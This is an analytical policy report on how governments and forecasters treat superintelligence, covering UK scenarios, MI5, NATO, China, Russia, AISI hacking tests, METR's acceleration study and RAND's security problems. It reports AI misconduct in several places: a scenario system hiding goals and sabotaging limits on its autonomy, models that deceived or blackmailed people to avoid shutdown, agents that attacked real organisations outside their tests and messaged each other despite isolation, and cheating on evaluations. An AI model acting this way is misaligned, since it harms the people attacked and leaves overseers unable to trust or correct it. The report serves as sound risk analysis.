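The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, has covered the subject at much greater length. Its *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, describes five futures. The Ministry of Defence was among the departments that contributed to the workshops. In the most extreme scenario, "Take-Off", the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Their advantage is large only in certain fields, including programming, AI research and cyber security, so they fall a little short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

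The scenario begins with an intelligence explosion, in which companies automate AI research and decades of scientific progress happen in a few years. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls the best systems. America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. China is close behind and has nationalised its AI sector. Both sides neglect safety, because even a small lead could leave a rival "blind and defenceless" against cyber attack.

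Meanwhile, the leading system has developed goals in training that its developers don't know about. It hides them, covertly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and has already gained control of critical systems. People still approve major decisions but rarely reject its advice. The office writes that, in the most extreme outcome, such a system could threaten human existence.

Take-Off therefore combines an intelligence explosion, an arms race and loss of control. This makes it a demanding test of a department's plan, but if the plan fails, the department may not know which of the three was responsible. An arms race in which AI stays under human control would call for different precautions from a loss of control without an arms race. The office says that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, so planners can consider the three separately.

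The office gave its scenarios no probabilities and states that estimating likelihoods was outside its scope. In 2023 it picked five major uncertainties about AI and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Staff eliminated the incoherent ones until 13 remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, which were not necessarily the most likely. The 2026 update adds new evidence and a sixth uncertainty, about jobs, but keeps the same general approach. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, so that departments can see what their own policies would change.

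Some parts of Take-Off are better supported than others. The office cites studies in which existing models deceived people or used blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it knows of no method that reliably makes a model act as its operators intend. Its evidence for runaway self-improvement is weaker. It expects full automation of AI research to require original insights and skill at tasks whose results are hard to check, and it notes that human decisions could slow down work in a highly automated laboratory. AGI might arrive well after 2030 if current techniques have a fundamental limit, or before 2030 if they keep improving with scale.

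The office also warns policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, partly because the term has no agreed definition. In the office's own text, the glossary requires human-level performance at most cognitive tasks, while the technical annex uses a definition that requires it at any cognitive task a person can do. The UK government had made a similar point in a 2023 paper, that a model's risks come from its capabilities and use, whatever it is called.

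The Department of Health and Social Care used Take-Off, along with the two scenarios in which AI progress continues at its present rate, to look for weaknesses in its strategies. It assumed advanced AI and asked how the health system would cope. This is the only worked example that the office published with the scenarios, so there is none for defence.

### MI5 and loss of control

Ken McCallum, the Director General of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in his annual speech on 16 October 2025 that the service needed to "scope out" the risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (*MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum, 2025). He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" but thought it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

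The passage on autonomous AI takes up only a few paragraphs of a speech mostly about terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. McCallum said MI5 was investigating 35 per cent more people for involvement in state threats than a year earlier and had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal plots backed by Iran, but he gave no case, date or likelihood for autonomous AI. He also did not mention AGI or superintelligence, though a system would not need to be superintelligent to evade control. A fairly ordinary one might do so by copying itself to an unmonitored server. The speech shows that MI5 had started to consider the problem, but not what it had concluded.

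Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, took up the warning in Parliament, tabling a question for debate on 8 January 2026 about how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. In a briefing for the debate, the House of Lords Library told peers that experts agreed AI systems could not currently undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. It described superintelligent AI as hypothetical. The briefing predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, so its statement about current systems should no longer be treated as up to date, though those incidents don't prove that people have lost the ability to stop such systems.

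The UK government's language was cautious. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". But the government's AI Security Institute also tests models for behaviour that might lead to loss of control, and the government paid RAND to study how to prepare for an emergency. RAND recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it. Until they do, officials could easily disagree over whether an emergency had begun.

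A year after his first warning, McCallum was much more direct. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) includes the development of AI among the main threats he described on 13 October. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he distinguished people's misuse of AI from the danger of AI itself, and said that humanity had no historical experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". This describes superintelligence without using the term. McCallum's point also limits his own authority on the subject, because if nobody has faced such an actor, MI5 cannot know from its century of catching spies how one would behave.

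McCallum worried most about AI's potential to help people make biological weapons, which he said had not yet happened. His firmest numbers again concerned states. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports a fourfold increase in threats from countries such as Russia, Iran and China. McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which will work with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Any work the centre publishes may provide the reasoning that the speeches left out.

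One former Defence Secretary, who long considered nuclear war the greatest danger to humanity, wants to go much further and ban superintelligence. The call appears in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, and is a personal view, not the government's.

### NATO

NATO's Science and Technology Organization, a network of researchers from the member states, produces the alliance's long-range technology forecasts. *Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040*, published in 2020, covered AI as one of eight emerging technologies, which also included quantum technology and hypersonic missiles. The 2025 edition, which looks ahead to 2045, describes six broad trends. The most relevant here is a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology. Others include biotechnology, access to resources and public trust.

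None of the six trends is specifically about AGI, so the subject gets at most part of a theme that already covers two other technologies. This is because the organisation helps allies decide which research to fund, and they can fund better sensors or new encryption now. However, the forecast runs to 2045, which includes the years in which the British planners think superintelligence is feasible, and an alliance that depends so heavily on American technology would have to deal with the consequences.

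NATO has a clearer position on control. Its 2021 AI strategy committed the allies to six principles of responsible use, including "governability", which requires them to be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle has no upper limit on capability, so on paper it would apply to a superintelligence. But it assumes that deactivation would work, whereas the system in Take-Off hides its misbehaviour until people depend on it.

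### China's army, regulators and AGI ambitions

Chinese military writers see "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI guides sensors, weapons and command, as the stage after mechanised and computer-networked war. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Some strategists in the People's Liberation Army also predict a battlefield "singularity", the moment when fighting becomes too fast for human commanders to follow. The American analyst Elsa Kania brought this idea to Western attention in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017).

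The word "singularity" can be confusing here because futurists use it for the consequences of an intelligence explosion, which the Chinese idea of a battlefield singularity does not require. If one side's software finds and attacks targets in seconds, the other side has to automate its decisions or lose, and quite narrow programs could work that fast. The Government Office for Science describes something similar in a scenario where target selection takes seconds instead of hours, even though AI progress has slowed and people remain better at strategy. Chinese articles about the battlefield singularity are therefore evidence of interest in speed and automation, but they give almost no indication of whether the army expects a superintelligence.

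Other Chinese documents address loss of control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee released in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The second version, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. China also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that AI could create unintended problems of control. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

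These texts weaken the common claim that Beijing doesn't take the problem seriously, but they don't show how concerned it is. The framework lists a danger without estimating its likelihood, and the agreement on nuclear weapons doesn't provide for inspections. A Chinese official could sincerely support both and still refuse to delay a model that seemed likely to give China an advantage over the United States.

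Whether the Chinese state itself is pursuing AGI is much harder to settle. The best evidence that it is comes from official statements and institutions. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI. The city of Beijing issued measures to promote it the following month, and a state-backed institute there has the phrase in its name. Several Chinese companies openly want to build AGI. The British scenario writers regard DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as "effectively public-private partnerships", which makes the companies' ambitions look more like the state's.

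However, *tongyong rengong zhineng* can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request, so the Politburo may not have meant AGI. The government's most concrete targets are for adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, and Xi has stressed practical applications. China could meet these targets without getting much closer to AGI.

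On balance, the public evidence suggests that China wants to lead in AI and is happy for its companies to try for AGI. It does not show that China has a national AGI project with its own budget, deadline and computing power, which the comparison with the Manhattan Project implies. The British defence planners' forecast for China covers missiles, space weapons, espionage and Taiwan, but not AGI. A secret programme is possible, and the Pentagon's committee may have better information, but a large programme would need amounts of chips and electricity that are difficult to hide.

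### Russia

Vladimir Putin made the best-known official remark about AI and power. In September 2017, while encouraging Russian schoolchildren to study technology, he told them that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He also said that he would not want anyone to monopolise it and that Russia, if it led, would share its knowledge. He did not define the AI he had in mind or explain how it would produce such power. Analysts have nonetheless quoted the sentence for years as though it were a strategic assessment.

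Russia's national AI strategy of October 2019 describes "universal (strong)" AI as a system able, like a person, to solve different tasks, think and adapt, which is close to AGI. The strategy calls this a difficult scientific problem and says that solving it could have harmful as well as beneficial effects. It does not forecast when that would happen or analyse deterrence.

Little other Russian government analysis of the subject is public. When the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, Russia's representative questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss it and preferred specialist forums. Russian military writing on AI mostly concerns drones, command systems and electronic warfare, where the war in Ukraine provides daily experience. Outsiders therefore have little basis for predicting how Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals,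 would react if it believed America was close to superintelligence.

### The US-China dialogue and the Security Council

Beijing and Washington began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and resumed them at the highest level after Trump and Xi met in September 2026. On 25 September the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to the American account, both sides had agreed to the name. Reuters reported that a Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other term.

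Trump's executive order defined the American name four days after the announcement. Under that definition the two names refer to the same thing, so the difference probably reflects Chinese reluctance to adopt Trump's branding more than disagreement over the agenda. Translation could still cause confusion, because the usual Chinese word for the hypothetical machine literally means "super intelligence". A Chinese reader might reasonably assume the governments had agreed to negotiate about that machine in particular.

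The incident channel may be more useful than the dialogue. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, an official could explain that nobody had ordered it, though the victim would have to decide whether to believe this. The arrangement could be worthwhile even without superintelligence, but it falls short of the joint pause that Senator Sanders wanted.

That same week, on 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that AI could be a risk to all, the Associated Press reported. They know more than most diplomats about unreleased models, and the warning ran against their companies' short-term interest in selling those models. But they also have a stake in how governments regulate the industry and their competitors. A briefing to the Council does not change its members' policies, so it is not evidence that China, Russia or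 any other member shares Altman and Amodei's view.

### Who plans for superintelligence?

The documents differ in how far they go.

| Body | Treatment of superintelligence | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Planning case for a system just short of it | "Take-Off" scenario, 2026 |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Mentioned as an unlikely contingency | 2040 forecast, 2026 |
| MI5 | Described, but not named | Director General's speech, 2026 |
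| Chinese standards committee | Mentions AI seizing control, at no stated level of intelligence | Safety framework, 2024 |
| Russian government | Mentions human-level "strong" AI | National strategy, 2019 |
| NATO | Silent | Principles of responsible use, 2021 |
| Chinese government, on defence | Silent | White paper, 2019 |

The two documents that do not mention superintelligence are several years old, and an omission from a public document is weak evidence of what a government thinks privately. Even so, the bodies that have gone furthest in discussing superintelligence had the least to lose by doing so. The Government Office for Science and the British defence planners each state that their work is not government policy, which lets them consider a future that ministers would have to defend spending money on. A Canadian workshop went further still, and its report, *AI National Security Scenarios*,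 urged governments to prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years. Among the official bodies in the table, only the British defence planners gave a rough likelihood for superintelligence. They rated it low but did not explain why.

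## What have government testers measured, and how far does it reach?

Tests of existing systems might provide some of the reasons that Britain's defence planners left out. The most informative official tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines many models before their release. Its clearest results concern hacking, which is fairly easy to score because the model either gains control of the network or doesn't.

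### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's simpler tests are short puzzles that each test one skill. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, and AISI noted that no model could solve any of them before April 2025. But real intruders have to link dozens of steps across many computers, sometimes over weeks, so a high score on single puzzles doesn't establish that a model could carry out a real intrusion.

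To test whole attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for an intruder to find. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that human experts would need around 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The model starts without any passwords and has to get through about 20 machines, according to a later Decoder article. Testers give it a goal and a limit on how much text it may process, then leave it to work alone. In April the limit was 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

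A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder range, "Zero Energy".

| Range | Results published | Model | Runs in which it finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
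| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could be due to chance. Average progress is a little more informative. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

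The Zero Energy result is more striking, because an older OpenAI model failed every time and two newer ones succeeded in every run they completed. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it has no planted route for an attacker and has many of the protections of a well-run firm. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for the same model, which may refer to its fastest run. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

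AISI also saw behaviour that it had not seen in any of its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This resembles small-scale scientific research, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes scientific creativity. But the testers set the goal, and the models could check immediately whether an idea worked.

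The range was also easier to attack than a real company's network. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off some standard Windows defences for technical reasons. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. But AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human helper could improve them.

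Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could by themselves compromise some share of British company networks. He based this assessment on the test result and on the security practices his agency commonly finds. He also said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

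An earlier private test had a different result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found in September that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but its attacks on fully hardened targets failed. The two results may be compatible, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and AISI's network lacked some defences. The meaning matters because a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber danger, if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Hacking is only one skill, so even this level is far short of superintelligence.

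### How far behind are Chinese models?

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American models at cyber tasks.

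AISI found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. All these Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so testers do not need the developers' cooperation. However, AISI warned that the comparison does not predict whether open models will match the later jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh predicted that open models comparable to Astra would probably appear during 2027.

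These tests cover only the models that Chinese companies have chosen to publish. Those companies may have better models that they keep unreleased, as American companies do, and neither institute could test a secret military system. The results are good evidence against the idea that China is years behind in AI hacking, but they are very little help in predicting who would reach superintelligence first.

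### When agents reached real systems

In 2026 AI agents attacked real organisations without authorisation. The largest known case happened in July, when agents taking part in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit research group that investigated the episode, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents should have been isolated from each other but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them.

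Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. AISI then had its own incident while comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models over 122 runs. In its incident report, AISI said that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later traced one unsanctioned attack to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and published a study of why the model had pursued it.

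These are real events, so they count as measured, and they partly answer the objection that simulated networks are too easy. They are also better evidence about control than any forecast. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack of 11 to 13 July ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents after this long delay. They had acted outside human direction, but people regained control, so the episode falls short of loss of control as security writers use the term.

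The agents' task in these hacking tests was to attack computers, but they chose targets outside the test. An agent that drafts contracts might never do anything similar. To study the problem safely, AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated opportunities to attack targets outside its assignment. The Next Web reported in September that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The more capable model completed these attacks more often, but two models are too few to establish that the problem grows with ability.

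Misconduct also affects test scores. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test, its score overstates the skill the test was meant to measure, although finding the flaw may also take considerable skill.

### What a time horizon measures

To compare models over several years, METR uses a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

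P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, because the two hours are the time a person would take.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR reported only that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It considers measurements above that unreliable because its current set of tasks has too few long ones.

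For example, if the curve's β is 1 and the longest tasks take 16 hours, a model that completes 80 per cent of those tasks has a calculated horizon of 64 hours, while one that completes 90 per cent has a horizon of 144 hours. With only ten such tasks, one extra success would more than double the result. Both horizons are extrapolations to tasks longer than any in the test.

AISI has met the same problem with its own time horizon, the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours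 and that each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but the published figures therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

The trend is still impressive. METR's results imply that the time horizon for software work has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in roughly two and a half years. Governments would have good reason to prepare for a system with that horizon, but it would not necessarily be superintelligent.

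METR's tasks are mostly programming, a skill that AI companies work especially hard to improve, as the forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out. The tasks also have clear goals and results that testers can score, whereas a general planning a campaign has neither and faces an enemy who will react to the plan. The time a person needs for a task is also not a very good measure of how hard it is for AI. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A time horizon on programming tasks, however long, cannot show that an AI has the breadth Bostrom's definition requires.

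### Does AI speed up AI research?

Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon usually fill this gap with Good's argument that AI will improve AI. Their argument requires present models to be good enough at AI research to build better successors, but not to be good at everything. The best evidence on whether this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

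Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and seeing results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measurement was an index combining scores on many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

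It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it called this figure very uncertain. On that estimate, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help. Staff mostly used the models as assistants, and METR saw only early signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. This acceleration is well short of an intelligence explosion, though one might begin this way.

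Anthropic's own figures for how much AI speeds up its work vary widely. In informal polls in October, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity is not the company's rate of progress. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey. Anthropic also said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that this implied individual researchers were more than twice as productive. The estimates shrink from 12 to about 2 as the measure moves from how productive people feel to how fast the models improve. Some shrinkage is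 to be expected, since researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Even the doubling may not last. METR's index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's finding but concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR arrived at a higher figure by including newer, unreleased models. About a year of faster growth, estimated from so few models, is not yet enough to establish a sustained doubling.

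The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks a likely driver of it is computing power used for experiments, as opposed to training. If so, the pace depends more on how many chips a company can buy, and less on a loop in which AI improves itself. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

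Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His second reason is fair if the acceleration is dangerous. But without that evidence, a defence ministry that wants to rely on the estimate has to trust METR, which depends on Anthropic for access.

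Tadepalli's other objection would apply even if every number in the report were correct. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, not whether an excellent AI researcher would soon become excellent at everything else. Progress in other fields may require data that a laboratory cannot generate on its own computers, such as the results of slow experiments or real negotiations. People who expect such a delay can accept all of METR's findings and still expect superintelligence to take a long time.

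### When do forecasters expect it?

Many forecasters nonetheless changed their minds in November. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (Defense One, 19 November) that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. AI was already speeding up research, and this might create a runaway loop.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, was among those that shortened their forecasts that month. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), it brought its timeline forward by five months and cited METR's report as its biggest new piece of evidence. The group now gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that by the end of 2027 an AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli calls this a prediction of superintelligence, and The Business Times describes it as the automation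 of all white-collar work. Bostrom's definition is stricter than either because it requires an AI to greatly exceed the best experts, not just match them.

The project's record shows how quickly such forecasts can change. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had superintelligence arriving in 2027. An update at the end of that year moved the date to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, and less than 11 months later the group again considered 2027 quite likely. Although it is sensible to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, a defence ministry that takes a decade or more to buy a submarine cannot plan around a date that moves by seven years and back within 20 months.

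Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is even more worried. Speaking for himself, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year, meaning AI far beyond human ability and strong enough to overthrow a government, at about one in three, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. He based this on METR's estimate and on the hundreds of mathematical results that the newest models had produced in about a month. According to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told an Indian conference that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. But he also calls AI's abilities "spiky", with AI already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but still weak in aspects of common sense.

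These forecasts are not fully independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of people who mostly fear catastrophe from AI. One of them, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is married to Christiano, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Most of the circle were also reacting to the same METR report, so if its estimate is wrong, their forecasts are probably wrong too. According to Mother Jones, the consensus even within this group was that the most extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

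The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large surveys of specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction), got very different answers in April and May. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

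| Forecaster | Forecast | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 35 to 65 per cent by the end of 2027 | AI that matches or exceeds top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Paul Christiano | About one in three within a year of November 2026 | AI far beyond human ability, able to overthrow a government |
| Alex Turner | Could be 12 to 18 months away | AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks, in NDTV's wording |
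| thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* | Somewhat under 50 per cent in 2027 | AI that can fully automate AI research |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |

Different definitions explain only part of the spread in dates. The institute's definition is demanding, but an AI that matched top human experts at virtually everything would come close to meeting it. The experts and the AI Futures Project therefore really disagree by decades. The experts answered before METR's report and the Zero Energy test, and some would presumably give earlier dates now.

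Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI specialists underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. But these forecasts were about what AI would do within a short period, and testers could check much of it. Someone who predicts next year's programming scores accurately has shown some understanding of AI progress, but their forecasts of superintelligence remain untested.

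## Could superintelligence give one state a decisive military advantage?

A defence ministry could know when superintelligence will arrive without knowing what its owner could do with it. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd considered that second question for AGI in their RAND paper of February 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, which divides the danger into five problems. A month later, Mitre presented them to a Senate subcommittee on cyber security in testimony with the same title (Mitre, 2025). Senator Rounds, who introduced the bill for a Pentagon AGI committee that July, chaired the hearing.

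"Wonder weapons" come first on the list. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in enemy networks that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to launch a cyber attack in return. He adapted the phrase from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire any. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of people. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave that June, notes that no wonder weapon exists yet.

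A state could also gain an advantage over its rivals without a single decisive weapon, through what Mitre calls a systemic shift. If armed forces adopted AGI on a large scale, it might change whether hiding forces is easier than finding them, whether a few precise weapons beat many crude ones, and whether headquarters or junior officers should make decisions. The states that adapted best would gain influence over the rest.

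The other three problems would not give anyone victory. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to an amateur how to make a dangerous weapon, although knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not enough to build one. It might pursue aims of its own. The race for AGI might also lead to war, because governments would act on what they believed a rival's system could do, whether or not they were right.

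Mitre warned that progress on one problem could set back another. In a video that RAND released with the testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". If the Pentagon did so and Beijing found out, China would have more reason to fear a surprise attack, which would add to the instability that Mitre also listed as a problem. Keeping the most capable models from the public would hinder amateur bomb-makers, but it would also slow down the companies and military units that have to learn to use those models. Rushing AGI into service would leave less time to find out whether it obeys orders.

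James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, goes through the same list in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He considers wonder weapons and systemic shifts too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or pre-emptive attacks, and would rather governments worked on keeping biological and chemical weapons away from amateurs. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so he means his argument to apply to superintelligence too.

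### From a better model to a better weapon

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a state with a superintelligence would have to complete roughly five steps: gain a lead in AI, gain a lead in the sciences that matter for war, develop a weapon that works, produce enough copies of it, and find a way to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. A cyber weapon could skip the production step because software costs almost nothing to copy, but every other route requires all five.

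The lead in AI has the best evidence behind it, because testers can compare today's models directly. The Cipher Brief puts open Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones, which is close to AISI's estimate. That lead would grow on the way to superintelligence if there were an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's AI kept speeding up its own improvement. The gap would close if progress slowed or the follower stole the leader's model.

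There is less evidence that a lead in AI brings a lead in military science. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has transformed how scientists predict protein structures. Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI will speed up engineering too, because its abilities have risen at roughly the same rate in different fields. He may be right about design work that engineers can do on a computer. But nobody has shown that AI speeds up research on detecting submarines, where scientists eventually have to take their instruments to sea.

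AISI's hacking tests are the closest thing to evidence that AI could provide a usable weapon. But a military network would probably be better guarded than AISI's simulated ones, and an attacker usually has to prepare without knowing exactly how the network works. There is no comparable test for missiles, aircraft or submarines.

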